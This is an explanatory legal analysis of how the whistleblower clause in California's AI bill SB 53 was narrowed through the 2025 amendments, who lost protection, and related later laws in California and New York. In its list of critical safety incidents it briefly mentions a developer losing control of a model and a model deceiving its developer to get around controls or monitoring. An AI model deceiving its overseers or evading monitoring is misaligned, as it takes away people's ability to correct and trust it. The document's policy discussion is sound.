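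Bullock and Arnold's warning about strict rules also applies here, because a company with a detailed protocol gives its employees more to report. The July version of the bill limited this problem by keeping the separate protection for catastrophic risks, so a company could not avoid reports of a severe danger by writing a weak protocol.

The new duties also covered security. A company's protocol had to describe how it protected unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. Unauthorized access to the weights counted as a critical safety incident. Someone in Leopold Aschenbrenner's position could therefore have reported that the company was neglecting its published security practices or had failed to report a theft to the state.

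Jacob Hilton, one of the "right to warn" signatories, had complained in 2024 that the public could not tell whether OpenAI was following its own testing rules. The July version of the bill protected employees who told the Attorney General that a company was not following its own rules.

### From critical risk to catastrophic risk

The print also replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk". The thresholds for casualties and damage stayed the same, but several other parts of the definition changed.

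Some changes helped employees. The clause now covered risks from a developer's "use" of a model as well as from its development, storage or deployment, so an employee could report a dangerous model that the company was running only internally. The model had to "materially contribute" to the harm, whereas the spring versions had required the developer's activities to "result in" it. An employee worried about a biological weapon would not have had to argue that the model alone would cause an attack.

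Other changes narrowed the definition. The deaths or damage now had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so an employee could no longer add up the losses from thousands of unrelated frauds. The harm also had to involve one of four dangerous capabilities, which largely matched the four causes in the spring versions. For weapons, the model had to be able to provide "expert-level assistance". For crimes committed by a model with little human involvement, the spring versions had covered most crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while the new definition covered only extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies. That probably made little difference, since a crime that kills a hundred people is nearly always a serious felony.

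Nothing in the group's whistleblower passage called for the new term or these limits. They may reflect the fact that the definition was now used more widely. In the spring it had determined only what employees could report, but in July it also determined what companies had to test for and disclose, which gave everyone involved more reason to argue about its exact scope.

### Which employers the July clause bound

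The July 8 version of the bill dropped the $100 million threshold for computing costs. It defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the whistleblower clause now covered workers at a company still training its first large model.

From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation, which could change which workers had protection without a vote of the legislature. But if the Attorney General found that smaller or less advanced developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to propose a solution to the legislature and could not add them to the definition by itself. Wiener attributed the power to redefine the term to the report, in which Bommasani and colleagues had called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to keep them adaptable.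 This advice gave Wiener an answer to Newsom's complaint that a fixed threshold could miss dangerous models.

The Attorney General also had to consider whether people outside a company could verify that it was covered. This would have mattered to whistleblowers, because someone deciding whether to speak up needs to know if the law applies, and many employees do not know how much computing power their employer has used.

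### Contracts and outside organizations

The May version of the bill introduced the ban on contracts that prevent protected reports and the separate provision for outside organizations that help a developer assess or manage severe risks. The July version kept both and extended them to cover breaches of the transparency duties.

The addition was valuable for testing firms. A developer's transparency report had to state how long an outside tester had access to the model before release, whether the tester was independent, and how the developer had restricted what the tester could say about the results. A testing firm would know better than almost anyone if those statements were false, and the developer could not use a contract to stop the firm from reporting that they were.

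A developer could still restrict what testers said to the public, and to officials about matters outside the clause, as long as it disclosed the restriction. The provision for outside organizations still did not ban retaliation. But individual contractors who worked on catastrophic risk counted as employees and had the clause's full protection until the September amendments removed them.

### How much the clause added to section 1102.5

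Section 1102.5 would also cover reports of breaches of the new duties. Bullock and Arnold had warned in April that an AI-specific clause for reports of illegal conduct would largely duplicate that section unless it added something new.

SB 53's clause added some protections. It covered contractors, expressly barred contracts that would silence workers, and had no exception for employers' rules on trade secrets. Developers also had to accept reports of breaches through the anonymous internal process. But an ordinary employee who lost their job after reporting that their employer had not followed a protocol would probably have relied mainly on section 1102.5, because SB 53's own clause still did not list damages. The July print introduced a civil penalty that only the Attorney General could seek, but left the amount blank. The privacy committee's summary does not make clear whether the penalty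 applied to retaliation.

### The report's influence on the July changes

There is good evidence that the report shaped the new duties. The privacy committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report", and Wiener wrote that he had drawn on it. In January he had left open the possibility of adding the group's findings, and the July 8 amendments came three weeks after the final report. The group had also argued for more public information about companies' safety practices, security and pre-release testing, and the July version of the bill required this information in all three areas.

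The idea of making companies follow a safety protocol came from SB 1047, which predated the report. Senator Wiener initially left those duties out of SB 53, so employees lost grounds for reporting, most of which they regained in July. The report's contribution was probably as much political as intellectual. Newsom had vetoed a bill with mandatory protocols, and now experts he had chosen were recommending that companies disclose their safety practices. Wiener's office also presented the duties as a way to put companies' voluntary commitments into law, which made the duties harder to describe as a new burden.

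The group had proposed considering whistleblower protection for conduct that was not illegal. SB 53 already protected employees who reported the gravest risks, even when the conduct was legal. Wiener handled the group's example differently, by making it illegal for companies to break their published safety protocols. This was easier for employees to use, because comparing a company's actions with its protocol is much simpler than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

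The bill's publication requirements and whistleblower protections now also supported each other. The group had summed up its philosophy as "trust but verify", with companies publishing information and others checking it, and it saw whistleblower protections as part of the checking. In the spring, SB 53 had protected whistleblowers without requiring companies to publish anything for them to check.

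### The July 17 amendments

The privacy committee approved the bill on July 16, by 10 votes to 0 according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and its amendments appeared in print the next day. The amendments kept the ban on retaliation but changed which companies it covered and what employees could report.

To count as a large developer, a company now also needed annual revenue of at least $100 million. The privacy committee wanted to avoid overburdening smaller startups. That is a good reason to exempt them from duties that require staff and paperwork, but a weaker reason to exempt them from a ban on punishing whistleblowers, which takes little work to obey. A startup can raise billions of dollars from investors and train an enormous model before it sells anything. Its employees would have lost the clause's protection, including the right to report a catastrophic risk that broke no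 law. The test also made it harder for employees to check whether they were covered, because private companies often keep their revenue secret.

Other amendments expanded what employees could report. They required developers to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability they would watch for, and to disclose when a model exceeded one and how they had responded. Developers also had to say whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, but they were not required to have that ability. They had 24 hours to notify law enforcement of an incident that posed an imminent threat. An employee who knew that a company had concealed a crossed threshold could have reported it as a violation of the law.

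From 2030, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit of whether they were following their protocols. The auditors would probably have counted as an outside organization assessing catastrophic risk, so a developer could not have used its contract to stop them from reporting a violation to the Attorney General.

The Attorney General also had to publish an annual summary of anonymized, combined information about critical incidents and whistleblower reports. SB 1047 would have let the state publish individual complaints after removing sensitive information. The summary was safer for whistleblowers and companies, but the public would have learned less from it. Even anonymized figures carry some risk when only a few companies qualify, because an employer might be able to guess who made a single report about an unusual subject.

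A summary could also have shown whether employees were using the state's channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative reported that, in preliminary results from its survey, very few AI company insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. It published no figures, and people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may not be typical. The July versions of the bill did little to address this distrust. They sent employees to the Attorney General's existing hotline and did not require the office to hire anyone who could judge a technical complaint.

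SB 53 had a new official title by August 7, when the bill's supporters wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The title, "Artificial intelligence models: large developers", no longer mentioned whistleblowers.

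## The September 2025 amendments and who lost protection

At the end of July 2025, SB 53's whistleblower clause protected large AI developers' employees, as well as contractors who worked on catastrophic risk. On September 5, a week before the Assembly's final vote, legislators narrowed the clause to employees whose jobs dealt with the risk of serious safety incidents. This removed the clause's protection from contractors and most of the developers' employees. Governor Newsom signed the bill with these changes at the end of September.

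### The prints of July 17, September 2 and September 5

Besides adding disclosure duties, the July 17 version of the bill made two changes that helped whistleblowers. It lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, according to the marked-up text in the privacy committee's July analysis. It also exempted employees' reports to the Attorney General from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents, so a company's secrets would not become public just because an employee had shown them to the state.

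The Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on August 20 and released it with amendments on August 29, by 11 votes to 1. LegiScan dates the amended print to September 2. The Assembly staff's floor analysis of that print put the revenue threshold for a large developer at $500 million, up from $100 million in July. It repeated most of the provisions listed in the July analysis but left out the yearly outside audits, so the committee had probably removed them. The amended print also required developers to "comply with" their safety protocols, whereas the July print had required only that they write, implement and publish them. "Implement" arguably already required compliance, but under the new wording an employee reporting a broken promise no longer had to argue that it did.

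Three days later the Assembly amended the bill again, this time on the floor. The new version replaced much of the whistleblower clause and many of the duties around it.

| | July 17 | September 2 | September 5 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers that may not retaliate | Developers above 10^26 operations with over $100 million in revenue | The same, with over $500 million in revenue | All developers above 10^26 operations |
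| Workers protected | Employees, and contractors who work on catastrophic risk | Same as July | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Danger they can report | A catastrophic risk | Same as July | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Outside audits from 2030 | Required | Probably removed | None |
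| Who receives companies' incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

The September 2 analysis is weak evidence by itself that contractors were still in the bill, because staff had copied the relevant sentence from July. Other sources support the date of their removal. The floor analysis of the September 5 print mentions only employees. On September 11 the privacy committee said "recent amendments" had removed contractors, and noted that these had gone into print late the previous week. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation into the bill's final weeks, also reports that the clause was rewritten between September 2 and September 5.

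The Assembly Judiciary Committee never reviewed the narrower whistleblower clause. In September, the privacy committee wrote that the merits of the whistleblower section were under the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction and that it had "thoroughly analyzed" the section. But the Judiciary Committee had heard the bill on July 1, when the clause still covered contractors and all employees, and the Assembly sent the September text back only to the privacy committee.

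### The limit to "covered employees"

The final version of SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 1047 had protected every ordinary employee of a covered developer and used a similar test only for contractors and unpaid advisers. The September amendments applied the test to ordinary employees and left contractors out.

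A critical safety incident can be any of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes harm;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

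Whether the clause protects an employee depends on their job, even when someone in a different job has better evidence. An employee who tests models for biological weapons capabilities clearly qualifies, as does one who runs the company's incident response. A product engineer who happens to see the test results probably doesn't, and neither does a finance employee who notices that managers have canceled the testing budget.

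Whether security staff lost protection is less clear. The July version of the bill counted any unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident. In the whistleblower chapter of the final law, the access must also result in death, injury or property damage, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A company could argue that a security engineer is responsible for preventing theft in general, not for the risk of harmful thefts. A court would probably reject this argument, since nobody can guard against only the harmful thefts, but the engineer would have to decide whether to speak up without a court ruling to rely on.

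The definition also might not cover two of the best-known cases from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting, and a company could dispute whether that made him responsible for managing the risk of incidents. He was also leaving the company when he refused to sign the exit agreement, and the definition still did not mention former employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo may have fallen outside his job.

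Employers have some control over who qualifies, because they assign responsibilities. A company could give formal responsibility for safety incidents to a team of ten, which would weaken the claims of everyone else who worked on safety. Under the July text, this would not have affected the protection of the company's own employees. There is no evidence that any company planned this in September 2025.

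The new definition also limited other parts of the clause. A developer still may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from making a protected report, but the clause no longer bars contracts that stop a product engineer from telling the Attorney General about a danger that involves no violation of law. Such contracts were the main complaint in the sponsors' letter of April 2025, and the final law did not resolve it for most staff.

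Covered employees can also safely report to fewer people inside the company. The July text let them report to anyone with authority over them, or to any other employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The final text requires that other employee to be a covered employee too. A safety evaluator who took a concern to the company's lawyers might therefore have less protection than one who told a manager, unless the lawyers' jobs included managing the risk of incidents.

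The law requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process to covered employees, but not to anyone else. To limit the process to covered employees, a company would have to ask people who report anonymously about their jobs, which could help to identify them. Most companies will probably find it easier to accept reports from everyone.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of a covered employee "unprecedented". San Francisco Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads cover any employee or contractor. By contrast, it reported, the final wording of SB 53 excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff at AI companies, as well as board members, freelancers and temporary workers.

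The case for the limit is that the people responsible for handling safety incidents are the most likely to understand the evidence, and their reports are less likely to be false alarms. Other employees can still use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code to report a breach of the new law. But that section does not protect reports of dangers that break no law, which were the main reason for a separate clause.

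### A "specific and substantial danger"

The July text required an employee to have reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The final text requires reasonable cause to believe that the activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The phrase closely resembles the test in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock and Arnold had pointed out to the governor's expert group in April. Under the federal law, the danger is enough by itself. SB 53 also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A federal employee could report a danger to twenty people without having to meet that second requirement.

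The word "specific" probably excludes general warnings. An evaluator who reports that a model gives detailed, accurate help with a particular pathogen is describing a specific danger. A colleague who reports that the company is moving too fast for its safety work to keep up probably is not, even if the colleague is right and the consequences would be worse. Many of the concerns that OpenAI staff raised in 2024 were general warnings like the colleague's.

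The words "public health or safety" may also have weakened the definition's coverage of financial harm. A catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in property damage even if nobody gets hurt. If an evaluator found that a model could steal billions of dollars from bank accounts without supervision, the July text would have protected the evaluator for reporting it. Under the final text, the company could argue that such a theft does not endanger anyone's health or safety. A court might read "safety" more broadly, and a lawyer could argue that legislators would not have kept the $1 billion figure if it protected nobody.

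The definition of catastrophic risk also narrowed between the July text and the final text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The July definition covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final one covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An evaluator who found that a model could help a human hacker shut down a hospital network could have reported this as a catastrophic risk under the July definition, but probably not under the final one. The final text also requires the harm to arise from a single incident, whereas the July definition had also allowed a single "scheme, or course of conduct".

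The September amendments also added several exclusions. Harm from information that is publicly available in similar form no longer counts, restoring a limit that SB 1047 had contained and earlier versions of SB 53 had dropped. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either. San Francisco Public Press objected that this leaves employees without protection if a federal agency accidentally kills people with an AI system, and noted that four AI companies had announced work with the Defense Department that July. The exclusion probably does have that effect when the agency's own lawful use creates the danger, but an employee could still report that the model would be just as dangerous if anyone else used it.

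San Francisco Public Press also wrote that the law generally protects employees only after someone has been hurt, which is a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines who counts as a covered employee, not what the employee can report. To be covered, an employee only has to be responsible for the *risk* of such incidents. The employee can then report a "danger", which by definition has not yet caused all its harm. Wiener told the newspaper in November that he thought the law protected reports "before or after" harm occurs.

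### The duties behind the clause

Employees can still report violations of the bill's other requirements, but the September amendments changed those too. The July version required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law instead requires a large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it "approaches" matters such as assessing dangerous capabilities and securing model weights. A company can meet that requirement with more general language, which will make it harder for an employee to show that the company broke its commitments.

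Protection for the engineer whose managers released a model with its biological weapons tests half finished now depends on the company's framework and the engineer's job description. If the framework commits the company to finishing such tests before release, releasing the model without finishing them violates the law. If the job description includes assessing or managing the risk of incidents, the engineer is a covered employee and can report the violation under the new clause. If it doesn't, the engineer has to rely on section 1102.5, which has an exception for employers' rules on trade secrets.

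The amendments also removed some duties, along with the violations tied to them. Companies no longer have to say whether they can shut down a model, or report to the state when a model first crosses one of their own danger thresholds. The July version would have required them to publish their assessments of risks from models they use only internally. Now they send summaries of those risks to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. A false statement about catastrophic risk is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. An employee with evidence that a public statement was false would therefore benefit from evidence that managers knew it was false.

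The final law sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million, down from up to $10 million in July. It applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Neither the privacy committee nor the Senate's floor analysts include retaliation in their descriptions of the penalty. A company that fires a covered employee for a protected report therefore seems to face a lawsuit from the employee but no fine under this provision.

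According to the floor analyses, the Assembly Appropriations Committee had also noted that the bill did "not clearly specify" which agency would enforce the whistleblower protections. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, had estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its work under the bill, and warned that it could do the work only with new funding. That estimate included reviewing companies' incident reports, a task the September amendments gave to the Office of Emergency Services, so the department's actual cost was probably lower.

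### Changes that helped whistleblowers

The final version of SB 53 bans retaliation by every "frontier developer", whatever its revenue. The July 17 print had exempted companies with very large models but little revenue. The final version kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the anonymous internal process and most of the other duties.

Employees therefore no longer need to know a private company's revenue to tell whether the ban applies to their employer, but they still need to know roughly how much computing power it has used. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a company cannot stay under the limit by counting only a model's first training run.

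The clause may also cover more models than the rest of the law. Wiener told the privacy committee on September 11 that the bill's requirements were limited to models above 10^26 operations, but that the whistleblower protections "do apply to smaller models as well", according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The wording supports him. The safety chapter describes a critical safety incident as involving a "frontier model", which must exceed the computing threshold, but the definition that Tech Policy Press and Greenberg Traurig quote from the whistleblower provisions refers to a "foundation model", which can fall below it.

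If a company has trained one very large model, a covered employee there can report a danger from a much smaller one. This comes close to SB 1047, which would have let employees of covered developers report dangers from any AI model, and it partly addresses the complaint about small models in Newsom's veto message. The rule doesn't help someone at a company that trains only small models, or someone worried about a specialized system that doesn't count as a foundation model.

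### Four workers with the same evidence

Suppose four people see the same test results showing that a company's newest general-purpose model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company is large enough for every version of the clause to apply. It has followed its own safety rules and broken no law. Each person tells the Attorney General, and the company punishes them for it.

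The first is a safety evaluator and the second is a product engineer, both on the company's staff. The third is a freelance red-teamer, whom the company has contracted to attack the model and find its weaknesses. The fourth is an outside scientist who advises the company on biological risks without pay.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
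| Safety evaluator on staff | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Product engineer on staff | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Contracted red-teamer | Protected | Unclear | Protected | Not protected |
| Unpaid adviser | Protected | Unclear | Unclear | Not protected |

The evaluator loses little protection. Test results about one model and one kind of weapon are specific, and a danger of this size is surely substantial unless the same help is already available elsewhere.

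The product engineer was protected under every earlier version but lost that protection in September. It is less certain that the July version covered the engineer, because a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce seems to have read it as limited to officers and people "involved with" managing severe risks. The privacy committee, however, described it as protecting "employees and contractors", without such a limit.

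The legal position of freelance red-teamers changed most often. The faulty March definition left it unclear whether freelancers were covered. The May amendments fixed the definition, and red-teamers then had clear protection for about three months. In September, the privacy committee noted that "third parties, such as red-teamers or auditors" were outside the clause. Its summary of the September text also does not mention the separate July rule against contracts that silence outside testing firms.

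It is less certain whether unpaid advisers lost protection. The March definition contradicted itself about them. The contradiction was gone by July, but the committee analyses mention only employees and contractors. The final law clearly excludes unpaid outside advisers because they are not employees.

Now suppose the company had also broken its published framework. The product engineer could report this to the Attorney General under section 1102.5, since the company would have violated a state law. The red-teamer and the adviser generally could not, because section 1102.5 does not cover independent contractors or volunteers. Contractors lost more than employees did in September because they had no general law to fall back on. According to San Francisco Public Press, contractors in the AI industry often outnumber employees.

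The red-teamer's one other option is to report to the Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. But the office does not have to review those reports, and a company that learned of one could end the red-teamer's contract without violating SB 53. A dangerous test result counts as an incident only if it leads to harm or the model has been deceiving its developer.

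### Who asked for the narrower clause

The privacy committee gave the only official explanation, writing that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Its examples include removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, but it did not say which opponents had asked for this. It did not list the limit to covered employees or the new danger test among its examples, so the legislative record contains no specific reason for either.

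One opposition letter did address contractors. In July the Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups wrote that the definition of "employee" should not include "non-employees like contractors", because including them could create "risks of misclassification later". The groups were presumably worried that lawyers would cite the definition in other disputes, since California companies owe employees many benefits that they do not owe contractors.

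But they also proposed that the bill protect a "covered person", a new term that would include both employees and contractors. That would have addressed the worry about misclassification and kept the red-teamer's protection. Instead, the drafters created the term "covered employee", which left out contractors. The published request therefore explains why the definition had to change but not why contractors lost their protection.

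In the same letter, the trade groups raised a broader fear that employees would abuse the clause to damage a company's trade secrets, intellectual property or reputation. They argued that "involved with" managing critical risk could describe anyone who worked on testing or on trust and safety. The final definition uses the narrower phrase "responsible for". The change matches their complaint and suggests that it had some influence, though the groups had not proposed that wording and wrote that they were still "exploring" ways to prevent abuse.

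The best evidence about private discussions comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. He told San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public relations harm of protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He said that if too many people could use the protections, the number who might do so unfairly "goes really high". He did not name the companies or say that they had asked for the amendments' exact wording.

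Gandhi was well placed to know, and he had little reason to invent pressure on a bill that his group, Encode, had sponsored, but he was also defending the result. Encode had signed the April letter arguing that secrecy agreements kept AI workers from going to the government. By the autumn, Gandhi was saying that the sponsors took the companies' concerns about trade secrets seriously.

Those concerns were reasonable, but other parts of the bill already addressed them. The clause protected reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists, so it would not have protected a freelancer who posted a company's secrets online. Reports to the Attorney General were exempt from public records requests. The September text also required officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another part of government. An investigation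 by the Attorney General could still have embarrassed the company, and limiting the number of possible whistleblowers does reduce that risk.

Governor Newsom's administration also took part in the negotiations. Wiener told the privacy committee that he had worked "with stakeholders including the administration" before accepting the floor amendments, and Adam Billen of Encode also said the amendments came from negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's SB 1047, so his staff had considerable influence. But neither Wiener nor Billen said what the administration wanted from the whistleblower clause. Billen said the amendments brought the bill closer to the recommendations of the governor's expert group, but that cannot explain why contractors lost protection. San Francisco Public Press wrote that the group had recommended protecting them. The group's report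 was more cautious, weighing the benefits of covering contractors against the drawbacks, but it did not advise legislators to leave them out.

Shortly after the bill passed, Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments. When the newspaper asked his office which organizations and individuals had taken part, a spokesperson replied, "We are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows it to withhold them. Wiener's office did confirm that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

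This evidence makes it likely that pressure from AI companies and their trade groups led to the narrower clause. It doesn't show which company or official asked to have contractors removed, or who wrote the definition of a covered employee. Anthropic's technical assistance could have concerned any part of the bill.

### The September 11 hearing

The Assembly had changed the bill so much on the floor that the bill had to go back to the privacy committee. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, allowed each side two witnesses with two minutes each. In his opening statement, Wiener went through the main amendments, including the new revenue threshold, the $1 million penalty and the loss of the Attorney General's power to issue regulations. He did not mention that the amendments removed contractors and limited the whistleblower protections to covered employees.

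No legislator asked about them. Wiener described the bill as protecting "someone who's working at a AI lab" who sees something dangerous, a much broader group than the bill's text covers. Bauer-Kahan called the whistleblower protections one of the bill's most important parts and said they would allow "individuals in these companies" to come forward. Her committee's staff had written in the hearing analysis that red-teamers and auditors were no longer protected.

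Anthropic sent a lobbyist to the hearing to support the bill. In its letter to the committee, the company said SB 53 relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also welcomed "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. Anthropic thus endorsed the narrower clause, though the letter does not show whether it would have opposed the wider one. It was the only frontier model developer on the committee's list of supporters. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them.

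The trade groups thanked Wiener for his changes but still opposed the bill. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless he amended it further, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among others, opposed it outright.

The first three groups objected to having any special whistleblower rules for AI. They argued that existing law already protected reports about AI safety and was clear because it covered only illegal conduct. They also thought the phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is risky. That objection has some merit, for employees as much as for companies. But the rest of their argument holds only if every serious danger from AI involves breaking a law. The groups cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a federal law that protects reports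 of dangers to public health or safety, but its whistleblower section deals with fraud, mainly against shareholders.

Some of the bill's early supporters were unhappy that the amendments narrowed its protections. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports tech whistleblowers, told San Francisco Public Press that her group found the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said her group had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" protections. The Senate's final analysis still lists both organizations as supporters, but the privacy committee had cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the amendments were less than a week old.

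### Passage and signing

The committee approved the bill by 12 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members not voting. (The Senate's floor analysis gives a provisional count of 45 to 7 because staff prepared it before the roll call was available.) The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes on September 13 by 29 votes to 8. It had passed the bill without opposition in May, but that version had no safety duties, so the eight September votes against the bill cannot be attributed to the whistleblower clause.

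The narrowing attracted little attention at the time. On the day of the Senate vote, Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) reported that the bill would protect "workers and contractors at AI developers", although the amendments had removed protection for contractors eight days earlier.

The legislature sent the bill to Newsom on September 23. He signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Secretary of State filed it that day as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. The safety duties went into the Business and Professions Code as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The whistleblower clause became a new chapter of the Labor Code, beginning at section 1107.

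## The final wording in later bills and disputes, October 2025 to December 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In September 2026, California enacted another AI law with a whistleblower clause. The clause protects employees in any job, but only at firms that audit AI systems, and only when they report their own employer. A bill in Congress would cover contractors and former employees of AI developers, but it had not passed by August 2026.

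### AB 1405 and the staff of AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Its author was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had helped widen SB 1047's whistleblower section as chair of the Assembly's privacy committee. The law creates a state registry of AI auditors, the firms and individuals that assess AI systems for someone else.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text. Under that text, a registered auditor may not stop an employee from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or from reporting misconduct through a new state website. The auditor also may not use "terms and conditions of employment" to keep the employee quiet, or retaliate afterward. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the auditor is breaking the new law.

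SB 1047's final text had named the same two state offices and used the same phrase about employment terms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes almost the same clause in the bill's April 3, 2025 version, five months before legislators limited SB 53 to covered employees, so AB 1405 was not a reaction to that change. Legislators later delayed AB 1405's registry by two years and dropped a rule on when auditors could disclose a client's confidential information, but left the whistleblower clause nearly unchanged.

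AB 1405 requires an audit report to describe whether the client followed its internal safety standards, as far as the audit covers them. Suppose a developer hires a firm to check whether it follows its published safety framework, and one of the firm's employees discovers that the developer released a model with its biological weapons tests half finished. If the firm's managers leave the finding out to keep the client, they break the law, and the employee can safely tell the Attorney General.

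If the managers include the finding, the firm has complied with AB 1405. The report goes to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to send it to the state. An employee of the firm who then told the Attorney General that the developer had ignored the report would get no protection from AB 1405, because the auditor had done nothing wrong. Section 1102.5 might help, since the developer had broken a state law and the section does not expressly require the violation to be the employer's own. But it would restrain only the auditing firm, so the developer could still stop hiring the firm.

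Freelancers gain even less. A single person can be an "AI auditor", so a freelancer who does one of these audits alone has to register but has no employer for the clause to apply to. Anyone can use the website to report an auditor, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees.

The law may at least apply to audits of frontier developers. The 2025 version covered only audits that a state statute required, and the committee noted that no such requirement existed. The final version covers any audit of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit of whether a developer was following SB 53 would seem to qualify. However, the clause binds only registered auditors, and the registry does not have to open until January 1, 2029.

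Enforcement is weak. The Government Operations Agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest it, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. The new chapter does not expressly let employees sue, so an employee who lost their job would probably rely on section 1102.5.

A coalition of industry groups including TechNet emphasized this overlap, telling the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the clause was "both unnecessary and potentially counterproductive" because section 1102.5 and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected people who reported wrongdoing. Trade groups made a similar argument against SB 53, but that bill also covered dangers that break no law. The argument is stronger against AB 1405, whose clause covers only violations of law. The clause does add an explicit ban on silencing employees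 through their terms of employment, with no exception for rules that protect trade secrets. Otherwise, an auditor's employee would be in much the same position without it.

Newsom signed a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. By 2028 the Government Operations Agency must begin selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The legislature's summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions no whistleblower protection. AB 1405 might protect these organizations' staff when their assessments count as covered audits, but again only for reports about their own employer.

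These limits matter more as AI companies give outsiders more access. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed that month to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed an accord with President Trump that calls for independent external auditors. These evaluators and auditors may see evidence that few of a developer's own employees see, but SB 53's whistleblower protections have excluded them since September 2025.

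### New York's different starting point

New York became the second state to regulate frontier developers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025. She signed it on the condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. The agreed version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as SB 53.

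Two of its differences from SB 53 would give employees more to report. New York requires developers to describe their safety measures "in detail", while California requires them only to describe how they "approach" each subject, and it is easier to tell when a company has broken a detailed promise. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An employee who knew that managers had kept an incident secret for a week could report a violation in New York but usually not in California.

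The RAISE Act does not let individuals sue under it. A worker punished by a company would probably turn to New York's general whistleblower law, which, unlike California's, also protects reports of dangers that break no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that most states protect only reports of legal violations, with New York as the exception. New York therefore had less need for a special AI clause. A product engineer at a California developer who reports a lawful danger still has no such law to rely on.

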